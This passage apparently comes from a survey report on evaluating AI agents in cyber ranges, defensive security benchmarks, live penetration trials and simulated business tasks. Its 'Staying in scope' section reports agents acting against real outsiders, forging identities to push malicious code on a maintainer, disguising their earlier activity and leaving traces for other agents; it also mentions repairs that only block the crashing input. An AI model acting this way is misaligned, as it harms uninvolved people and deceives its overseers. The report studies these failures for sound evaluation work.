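The FrontierCyber figures are shares of challenges solved, and the others are average success rates. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges (91%) at least once. On FrontierCyber as a whole, it solved 86 of 226 (38%). Someone could therefore make the model look dangerous or harmless by choosing the suite.

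They could also choose how to count successes. The model succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 long scenarios, which sounds much better than an average of 59%.

The short challenges were of little use for comparing the two models because GPT-5.6 Sol already did well on most of them. FrontierCyber showed the largest change. Its difficulty tiers are predictions, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the tiers don't reliably rank difficulty for this model.

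Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the assessment, concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result, since AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two tests use different kinds of target. A company network has many connected machines, and an attacker needs only one route through them, while a single well-made product offers far fewer openings.

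Tests on real software can also have unrealistic conditions. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a previously unknown weakness in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. With normal settings, a complete attack would have needed a second weakness.

### An open range

The Last Ones isn't openly available, so outside researchers can't rerun AISI's test. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of ranges that anyone can download. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 weaknesses. Of these, 18 were undisclosed, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers added the other 36. The second part has eight company-like networks with 156 machines, of which 43 lie on a route through the networks and 113 are decoys. On some networks, another AI agent acts as a defender and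 reacts to suspicious activity.

The researchers can vary how much the agent knows at the start. At the lowest level, it gets only an address. At higher levels, it gets a map of the network or the location of the weak pages, and then details of the weaknesses. Comparing the levels helps show whether an agent has trouble finding a weakness or exploiting it. Each run is limited to two hours, and to 150 steps for a web application or 500 for a network.

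The scoring software checks each attack itself rather than relying on the agent's report. To confirm an attack on a database, for example, it checks whether the attack can read a random string stored there. It also checks that the agent used a weakness on the official list. On the networks, it looks for markers on each machine that distinguish limited access from full control. The official list makes scores comparable, but agents got no credit for other real weaknesses they found, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI.

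The best of the six systems was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. With no hints, it completed an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With the most detailed hints, those averages rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. Of the 31 web weaknesses it found over three runs, 14 turned up in only one run, so its pass^k would be well below its average.

GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, and the time limit was tight. A two-hour limit would have cut off all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. The scores are best read as a comparison of six systems under the same short time limit.

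The treatment of refusals also affects the comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 network trials for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its success rate. Leaving them out suits a test of capability, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know how often an agent finishes its job, because a refusal leaves the work undone.

The traces show what went wrong in many failed runs. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web weaknesses that were two interactions away from the starting page and 11% of those six away. On the networks, agents wasted effort on machines that had no weakness. They also repeatedly triggered honeypots, which are fake services that exist to catch intruders, and left warnings in the logs. A human defender could have used either to spot them.

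### Finding where a run failed

An agent can fail a long test before reaching the part the tester cares about. When AISI tested the first version of Mythos Preview on the Cooling Tower range, the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell such cases apart. In its main task, which appears to test memory, the agent has to find a value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value again. The researchers mark several checkpoints along the way and credit one only when the trace contains evidence that the agent reached it. They call the most important checkpoint "exposure", the point at which the agent first has what it needs to use the skill under test. In this task, exposure happens when the agent sees the value, so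 a run in which it never sees the value doesn't test its memory.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, completed 5 of 15 runs. From that score alone it seems to have a poor memory. But it saw the value in only 6 runs, and it completed 5 of those. The overall success rate is the product of the two stages:

6/15 × 5/6 = 5/15

Nine of the ten failures therefore happened before the memory test had begun.

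The traces suggested that the cause was the agent repeatedly trying to connect to the wrong kind of service. To test this, the researchers generated 92 versions of the task and ran each one once with a hint about which kind of connection each service used, once with a placebo message of the same length but no useful information, and once with neither. The hint didn't reveal the value or where to find it.

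Faults in the testing software spoiled five of the comparisons. In the other 87, the agent saw the value 83 times with the hint (95.4%) and 57 times with the placebo (65.5%). The outcomes differed in 32 versions, and in 29 of those the agent saw the value only with the hint. If the hint made no difference, either run would be equally likely to do better in each of the 32, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 3 in a million.

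Splitting the score this way could make the later stage look easier than it is, if the runs that reach exposure are the easy ones. The experiment gives some evidence against this. Among the runs that saw the value, 86 of 88 succeeded with the hint and 63 of 65 succeeded with no message, so the extra runs that the hint brought to exposure did about as well as the rest.

The explanation didn't hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same hint made the model less likely to see the value, and seeing the value no longer reliably predicted success. A fix for an agent's main problem may therefore not help after the next model upgrade.

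The method also depends on knowing where exposure occurs. This is easy in a small, purpose-built task but would be much harder on a range like Zero Energy, where the agent can take a route nobody planned.

### Staying in scope

An accurate record of the steps an agent completed on a range can still omit the most important thing it did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

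The behaviour occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, and in 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, which produced both of that model's actions. These rates apply only to a very specific set-up, and most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

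AISI discovered this because its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. Counting completed steps or checking for final success would not have revealed it. Cheating on a flag task mostly makes the score wrong, but in this case people unconnected to the test became targets.

The test design was partly to blame. Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outside people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

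The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Those later runs didn't start from a clean state, even if AISI had reset every machine in the range.

Other testers had the same problem as AISI. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

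AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Testers who want to know whether an agent stayed in scope also have to record violations separately from the score.

### What a range can't show about a real organisation

The largest gap in these tests is the lack of active defenders. The Last Ones doesn't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm, and nobody was there to respond to alarms on Zero Energy. Neither range can show whether an intruder would stay hidden, keep its access or do serious damage before someone stopped it. Irregular's figures are a reason for caution on this point, because evasion was the only short-task category in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor.

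Adding a simulated defender helps, but real defenders vary widely. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described authorised attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, on two real organisations. The attackers gained broad control at both, but only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. A simulated network with one standard defender couldn't represent both organisations.

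Simulated networks also leave out things that real ones contain. Zero Energy had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. Few networks now run entirely on an organisation's own premises, because most organisations rely on outside providers to manage logins. These omissions can make the test harder as well as easier, because a larger and messier network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

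Even a perfect range simulates a made-up company, so testing on it can't show how exposed a particular organisation is. That requires testing the organisation's own systems, as AISI did with its cloud environment in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

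## Security work judged by its results: investigating, finding and fixing

An organisation that tests its own systems has to find out whether somebody could break in, work out which problems are real, fix the ones that matter and check that the fixes work. Defensive security is therefore a business process, and an agent can do well at one stage and badly at the next.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* groups the work into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them. For testing purposes it helps to split it further:

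| Stage | Useful result | What published tests check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices a real problem | Share of known or planted problems found |
| Investigate | An account of what happened, with evidence | Facts recovered from logs and disks |
| Confirm | Real problems separated from false ones | Attacks recognised, false alarms dismissed, invalid reports |
| Prioritise | The most serious problems handled first | Seldom checked directly; some scores weight findings by severity or price |
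| Repair | The cause removed and the system still working | Whether the original attack or crash still works |
| Verify | Separate evidence that the repair holds | Further attacks, ordinary use, the developers' own tests |

### Telling attacks from false alarms

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) write in *SIR-Bench* that "real investigations have no flags". They work for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and built their benchmark from the company's records of past security incidents. After removing customers' details, they extracted 129 patterns and replayed them in test cloud accounts, with variations that a language model wrote and security engineers reviewed. This produced 794 cases, and the agent has to distinguish the 475 attacks from the 319 cases of harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as routine administration.

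AWS's own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Operational data suggest that experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The analysts weren't working on the same cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies that the agent dismissed only about 69% of false alarms overall. It dismissed fewer than half of those about malicious files.

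How much work such an agent saves depends heavily on how many alerts are real. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are attacks. At the headline rates, the agent would pass on about 49 of the attacks and 253 of the false alarms. The staff would have about 700 fewer alerts to read, but about five in six of the remaining alerts would be false.

An agent can reach the correct verdict after a poor investigation, so Begimher and colleagues also count "novel" findings, which are facts the agent had to search for because they weren't in the alert, such as which other accounts an intruder used. They report that the agent found 41.9% of the novel facts that engineers had listed for the attacks. But their breakdown gives the same figure for the best of the four attack types and 18.0% to 35.7% for the others. If the breakdown is right, the true average is lower, probably closer to a third.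 The agent was therefore much better at recognising an attack than at finding out what the attacker had done.

### Following the evidence

Investigators often start with one alert and follow names, machines and addresses from one log to the next. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) turned this process into a question-and-answer test, *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They staged eight attacks on a fictional company's demonstration network and stored the resulting records in 57 tables, which the agent can search with database queries.

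To write the questions, the researchers built a graph that linked every alert to the accounts, machines and other items it mentioned. They then picked two alerts from the same attack, gave the agent the details of one and asked for an item connected to the other. The path between the two alerts contains clues that an investigator might find on the way. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer can earn 0.4 for containing the last clue before the correct answer, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on.

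On the 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 0.606, and the much older GPT-4o scored 0.293. The comparison includes no models from the second half of 2026. The score mixes full and partial answers, so 0.606 doesn't mean the model answered 61% of the questions correctly.

The questions favour attacks that security software has already detected. In one experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.459 with only the alerts, 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. Removing the raw logs, which made up most of the evidence, made the test easier because the questions had been built from the alerts. A good score is therefore better evidence that an agent can connect existing alerts than that it can find an undetected intruder.

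*CyberSOCEval*, by Deason, Bali and colleagues at Meta and CrowdStrike (2025), tests the reading that analysts do rather than their searching. Models receive either a record of what a malicious program did or a report on a group of attackers, then answer multiple-choice questions about it. An answer counts as right only if it includes every correct option and no wrong ones. Models from 2025 got 23–34% of the questions about malicious programs right and 43–53% of those about reports. With ten options, a random selection would be right about once in a thousand tries, so the models evidently understood a good deal, but they often missed a correct option or included a wrong one. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis and alert triage, and likewise concluded that their reasoning and reliability still needed improvement.

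### From investigation to a clean-up plan

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the process than these tests. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk afterwards. The agent gets the disk, the alerts and the results of some routine security scans. It has to write reports on the intrusion and the machine's weaknesses, and then a plan for cleaning up. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off an alert, so an agent that just works through the alerts will miss most of what happened.

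Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. At each one, an agent can earn three points for detection (noticing the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause) and two for planning (the correctness and completeness of its proposed fix). Three language models grade the reports, and the researchers average their scores.

All 23 models scored higher on detection than on planning. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 79.0% on detection and 65.7% on planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model got full marks on any machine. The plans usually started well, by stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but many left out later steps such as checking that the company's service still worked or replacing stolen passwords, which an attacker could use to get back in.

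There are reasons to be cautious about Claude Opus 4.7's lead. It refused to investigate one of the ten machines, so the researchers averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would reduce its scores to 71.1% and 59.1%, and several models would score higher on detection. Opus 4.7 was also one of the three graders. The agents only wrote plans, so the results don't show whether they could have carried out those plans on a running system without breaking it.

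### Finding a flaw and proving it

Other defensive work involves searching software for flaws before an incident occurs. This search is hard to grade automatically because a tester can't always know in advance which flaw an agent will find. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by comparing versions of the same program. It includes 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw.

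In the search task, the agent submits a program that demonstrates a flaw. The grader runs it on the current version of the software and then on versions in which the researchers have repaired a known flaw. If the program works on the current version but fails on a repaired one, the agent is credited with finding the flaw repaired in that version. An agent also gets credit if its program breaks one of the system's basic requirements, for example by making the server unavailable. In a separate repair task, the grader checks that the system still works and that a prepared attack now fails.

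With up to three attempts per task, the best agent of 2025 succeeded on 12.5% of the search tasks, worth $3,720 in bounties. The best repair rate was 90%, worth up to $14,422, but repair was much easier because the agent was told which flaw to fix. Both figures are old. The dollar values give some idea of priority, since a $30,000 flaw counts for more than a $10 one, but they are only a rough guide because a company's bounties also depend on its budget.

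DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, based its scoring more directly on the work that a report creates for other people. Seven teams reached the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The scored projects, all based on real open-source software, contained 63 known flaws, most written by the organisers so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training.

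A proof that a flaw existed earned 1 to 2 points and a working repair earned 3 to 6, because a repair saves a developer more time. Early submissions earned the most. A system could also group the proof, repair and other evidence for one flaw into a single report. A correct grouping earned up to 7 points and an incorrect one could lose 7, because a developer who trusts a muddled report may waste hours on it.

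The organisers also reduced a system's points on each project if many of its submissions were wrong. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. Although mild, the penalty decided second place, because Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before it was applied and finished 8.7 points behind.

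Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits scored 219.4. Zhang, Park and colleagues, several of whom helped build the winning system, attribute most of the gap to stability. Some rival systems stopped working partway through, possibly because one very large project filled their disks. Another team did well at proving that flaws existed but lost most of its repair points because of a bug in the software that submitted its repairs. Ordinary automated testing could trigger 34 of the 63 flaws, and the researchers estimate that a system reliably applying standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

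The systems were reliable during the competition, and all seven teams published their code. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that others largely couldn't use them because they depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. After the researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight real projects.

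### Repairs that only stop the crash

The usual test of a repair is to rerun the input that crashed the program and see whether it crashes again. An agent can pass by blocking that one input or by deleting the feature that contains the flaw.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built the 213 repair tasks in *PatchBench* by moving old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewriting the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't simply remember the published fix. They also chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. For each task, they checked the correct repair by hand and used automated tools to generate harmless inputs and inputs that triggered the same flaw in other ways. An agent's repair had to stop all the crashes, give the same output as the correct repair on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's existing tests.

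The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but passed all the checks in only 59.2%. The 11 agents averaged 83.1% and 45.3%. The crash test was also a poor way to rank agents, since one running on GPT-5 came fourth on that test but eighth on complete repairs.

The stricter checks seem to have caught real mistakes. The researchers examined 18 of Codex's repairs that had failed only because the program's output was wrong, and none had properly fixed the flaw. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The top three systems from DARPA's competition, updated with newer models, did worse than the best general-purpose agents.

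The researchers deliberately chose flaws that are hard to locate, so 59.2% is probably too low an estimate for everyday repairs. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap on 112 real bugs chosen without that restriction. Their stricter check used the tests that the original developers had added when they fixed each bug.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
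|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's repairs that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. The older tests barely distinguished the models because they didn't cover the behaviour that the repairs changed. For example, one possible fix for the programming language PHP stopped a crash by rejecting a combination of inputs that PHP is supposed to accept. It passed all the older tests but would have broken programs that relied on that combination.

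The developers' tests can reject a reasonable repair because they reflect one team's idea of how the software should behave. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. In one run, the agent fixed the bug correctly and then improved a test file that the grader later tried to change. The changes conflicted, and the grader marked the repair as a failure. Le and colleagues now restore such files before grading.

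The information an agent receives can matter as much as the choice of model. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, its success at stopping crashes in C and C++ programs rose from 72% to 92%. The gain was five bugs out of 25, in single runs, but it was larger than the difference between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7 on the whole set. Agents with web access or the project's full history could also find and copy the real fix. A published repair rate therefore means little unless the tester says what information the agent could access.

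### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gave ten security professionals and several agents the same job on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Unlike a benchmark, the network had no prepared answers. The Stanford-led team paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. It also entered its own agent system, ARTEMIS, in two versions that used different models, and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

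Participants reported flaws, and the researchers and the university's IT staff checked the reports together. Each valid flaw earned points for its technical difficulty and its severity. Severity points ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | Total score | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | – |
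| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | not given |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | – |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It also came second when flaws were scored on seriousness alone, without the extra points for difficulty, although two professionals found more valid flaws. Its weakness was false reports, which eight of the ten professionals avoided entirely. Nearly half the reports from the cheaper version were invalid.

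Lin and colleagues compare an agent that cost $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the stronger version of the agent, which came second, cost $59. Neither of the agent's figures includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times or the member of the IT department who monitored the network for trouble.

The choice of harness also mattered more in the trial than on capture-the-flag tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler harness, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with the simpler harness, which stopped in under two hours. ARTEMIS could keep notes, run several lines of work at once and continue for hours, none of which helps much on a short puzzle.

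People and agents missed different things. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, something ARTEMIS did badly. ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that the professionals couldn't open in their browsers. When the researchers later gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, which suggests it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them.

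The sample was too small for a proper statistical test. A normal engagement lasts one or two weeks, which might favour either people or agents. The IT staff knew about the trial and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show how well people or agents would have avoided detection. The models are also now more than a year old.

### The British government's pilot

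In 2026 the British government tried a similar approach on its own software. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a month of weekly in-person sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search their public code for flaws. GC3 chose public code partly because departments had checked it before publication and could share it with AI companies without much further review.

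GC3 gave the teams access to the models and let them build their own tools. It describes three designs:

- One team passed each project through six agents in turn, each of which checked and challenged the previous one's work. In one case an agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and decided what to escalate.
- Another team started with traditional scanning software, which produced a ranked list of possible problems. A model used the list as leads while reading the code, other agents looked for ways in which several small problems could combine into a serious one, and a final stage checked whether the findings were plausible.
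- A third organisation had already audited hundreds of its services. It turned what it had learned into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that different people could apply the same checks to every project.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some were critical, and others were already known and under control. GC3 says that the organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

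This is better evidence of useful work than a benchmark score because the repairs made real government services safer. But GC3 doesn't say how many findings were critical, how many of the 407 the organisations repaired, how many turned out to be false, or how many hours staff spent checking them. The £32 covers only the models' share of the work, so the cost per confirmed flaw could be much higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* opens by saying that the government had patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, which goes further than GC3's account.

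GC3 found that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Badly chosen targets wasted tokens, and weak filtering left more checking to security teams that were already stretched. It concludes that triage is essential, and that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Each confirmed flaw still had to go through the organisation's normal process for prioritising, reviewing and installing fixes, and a sudden increase in findings can overwhelm the people who run it.

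GC3 also concludes that, for scanning code with models near the frontier, the choice of model matters less than how a team uses it. That may be true, but it doesn't carry over to the rest of the process. In the repair tests by Shen and colleagues, agents using the same harness completed between 31.5% and 58.2% of the tasks, depending on the model.

### AISI's test of its own cloud

AISI spent two weeks testing a staging copy of its research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real users or data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work. Its staff tried three methods: asking a coding agent to review the source code, letting an agent explore the running system by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each action.

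Reviewing the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but it was also the noisiest. When an engineer who knew the platform examined the reports, many of the problems were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already mitigated elsewhere in the system. The models' severity labels were therefore a poor way to set priorities. Sorting through the reports took so much time from AISI's most experienced engineers that the method with the least preparation needed the most human work overall.

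The other two methods took longer to set up but gave clearer results. Both found a serious weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000.

Because the agent had to act on a running system, the exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one detected some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain other identities. Reviewing source code or checking for a captured flag couldn't have revealed this difference.

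### Comparing the live trials

| | University network | Government code | AISI's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 9 of 11 and 6 of 11 reports from ARTEMIS | 407 findings, number valid not given | Several, no count |
| Human work | Constant supervision and checking by IT staff | Expert review, hours not given | Source review took the most, hours not given |
| Model cost | $944 and $291 for 16-hour runs | £13,000 | Under £1,000 |
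| Repairs | All identified flaws | All critical flaws | The serious flaws it describes |
| Compared with | Ten professionals | Nothing | Three methods, several models |

The largest gap in these records is how much human work the trials took. Tokens were cheap in all three trials, and expert attention was the bottleneck in both British ones. Neither British report gives the hours people worked, so a manager couldn't use the reports to estimate the cost of each confirmed and repaired flaw.

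The organisations also chose their own targets. Public government code, a university's computer science network and a research platform aren't a random sample of what companies run. GC3 and AISI reported on their own projects, and each did the exercise once.

Neither British trial had a control group, such as a similar team searching the same systems without AI. Skilled people who set aside their normal work to look for flaws might have found some of them without AI. One of GC3's teams could have provided a partial comparison because it ran traditional scanners before using a model, but GC3 doesn't report how many of that team's findings the scanners had already caught.

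## Turning a business process into a repeatable test

Nobody can rerun the live trials on the university network or the British government's code under the same conditions. To find out whether an agent handles access requests correctly every time, an organisation has to give it the same request repeatedly. That isn't practical with real employees and accounts, so test builders invent a company.

### The parts of a test world

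Li and colleagues built their 507 business tasks on Thinkingbox, software developed mainly at Microsoft that runs an agent inside an invented company. They write each task as

x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

where x is the task and the other symbols are its parts:

- b₀ is the starting records, meaning everything in the company's databases before the agent begins.
- g is the user's goal, including the opening message and the facts the user can supply later.
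- T is the set of tools with which the agent can look up or change records.
- U is the simulated user's behaviour.
- C is the set of hidden checks that decide whether the run passes.

The agent also gets the company's written policy, which has no symbol of its own but determines much of what counts as a correct outcome. The agent can query the databases only through the tools, and it has to handle any errors the tools return.

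### An employee asks for more access

In one task, Daniel Wright, an employee at a fictional online bank, writes, "Hi, I need help upgrading my Admin Panel access." The Admin Panel is an internal application.

In the starting records, the HR system lists Daniel as an active employee and a Customer Support Lead. The login system holds 12 access records and shows that he has had read-only access to the Admin Panel since May 2024. The support system holds five tickets.

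The bank's policy lets second-tier customer support staff edit non-personal data in the Admin Panel by default. Before changing anyone's access, the agent must check what access they already have. If the requested level is different, it must treat the upgrade as a new access request.

Daniel's opening message leaves out nearly everything the agent needs. He doesn't give his email address or explain that he has read-only access until the agent asks. He then adds that he was recently promoted to Lead and believes he should now have write access.

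The agent has to check Daniel's claim by looking up his role and current access, then work out which level of write access the policy allows. It must then remove his read-only access, grant the new level, confirm that the change worked and record it in a ticket. The removal has to come first because the tool that grants access returns an error if the employee already has access to the application. The expected solution includes no separate approval, presumably because the new level comes with Daniel's job, though other access tasks require one. The hidden checks test whether the agent made the required changes to the records and whether it made any others.

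### A fresh copy for every run

Suppose an agent handles Daniel's request correctly and the tester reruns the task on the same databases. Daniel already has the access he is asking for, so an agent that did nothing would still leave him with the right access. A failed run can also leave behind changes, such as a stray ticket, that make a later, correct run fail.

Thinkingbox therefore restores b₀ before each run and gives the run its own tool session, so no two runs share database rows, stored tool results or changes to the records. This prevents the kind of carry-over between runs that AISI had on its cyber ranges. Thinkingbox also fixes the date, so a payment seven days overdue in one run is seven days overdue in the next.

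Each task has its own starting records; they are not shared across the company. In another of the bank's tasks, for example, Daniel Wright works in sales and has a problem with the office Wi-Fi.

Even with the records reset, the conversation varies between runs because the agent's model and the model playing Daniel both generate text partly at random. Each run still starts with the same records and goal. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, the tester can look for the cause of the eight failures in the agent's choices or Daniel's wording, and can rule out changes to the records left over from earlier runs.

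### What the 507 tasks cover

| | Retail | Hotel booking | Car insurance | Bank IT support | Consulting IT and HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 98 | 104 | 100 | 104 | 101 |
| Length of policy (words) | 945 | 3,684 | 2,471 | 3,392 | 1,747 |
| Company systems | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Database rows | 86 | 98 | 72 | 151 | 231 |
| Tools that change records | 16 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Tools that only read them | 17 | 28 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
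| Average actions per task | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

A new employee could read the longest of these policies in about 15 minutes. The databases are also tiny. An agent at a real retailer would have to find the right order among millions and more often tell apart customers with similar names.

The tasks are based on confidential support cases that the researchers obtained through private agreements and rebuilt with invented people and companies. They don't claim that the tasks are a representative sample of office work. They also kept only tasks with a single correct final state, which makes grading objective but excludes cases where sensible employees might do different things. A high score would therefore show that an agent can apply clear rules to messy requests, but it would be much weaker evidence of the agent's judgment in situations the rules don't cover.

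### From τ-bench to the enterprise tests of 2026

Much of this design comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Earlier tests of tool use mostly gave the agent all the information it needed in one instruction. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) added a written policy and a customer, played by GPT-4, with instructions the agent couldn't see. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

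In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money. Her instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The preference about money leaves only one correct outcome, so a program can compare the final database with the expected one. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the ones the agent rarely or never solved.

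A year later, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the simulated user tools too. In its telecom tasks, the agent can switch on roaming in the phone company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. Models from 2025 succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

Barres and colleagues also generated the telecom tasks automatically. Each building block includes a function that creates a fault, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. Combining the blocks produced 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. They used software to confirm that the repairs solved each task and that the task stayed unsolved until the last repair was in place. This method produces many tasks with reliable answers for little effort, but the tasks are all variations on the same few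 phone problems.

In March 2026, Sierra followed with τ³-bench, which adds live voice conversations and tasks that require searching large collections of company documents. It also includes outside users' corrections to the older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections aren't strictly comparable.

Other benchmarks have made the tasks longer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emotional customers, reports an average of 6.5 tool calls per expected solution and 173 tools, compared with 3.0 calls and 28 tools for τ-bench.

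Thinkingbox extended the approach from customer service to IT and HR support inside companies. Banerjee, Lan and Cao built the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. The tasks span nine business areas, and each has a "contract", a list of conditions that can cover the agent's actions and their order as well as the final records. The contract can also list tools the agent must not use and records it must not change. Banerjee and colleagues ran a reference solution for every task from a fresh copy of the records to check that the task was possible.

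Sierra, Microsoft and Salesforce all sell AI agents to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in what these tests measure. But they have published the tests' code, which lets outsiders look for faults, as the corrections to τ-bench show.

### Dividing the work among several agents

In Daniel's case, a single agent reads his HR record, changes his access and writes the ticket. Many organisations would split this work between departments, partly so that nobody has too much power. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such an organisation with 11 agents in six departments.

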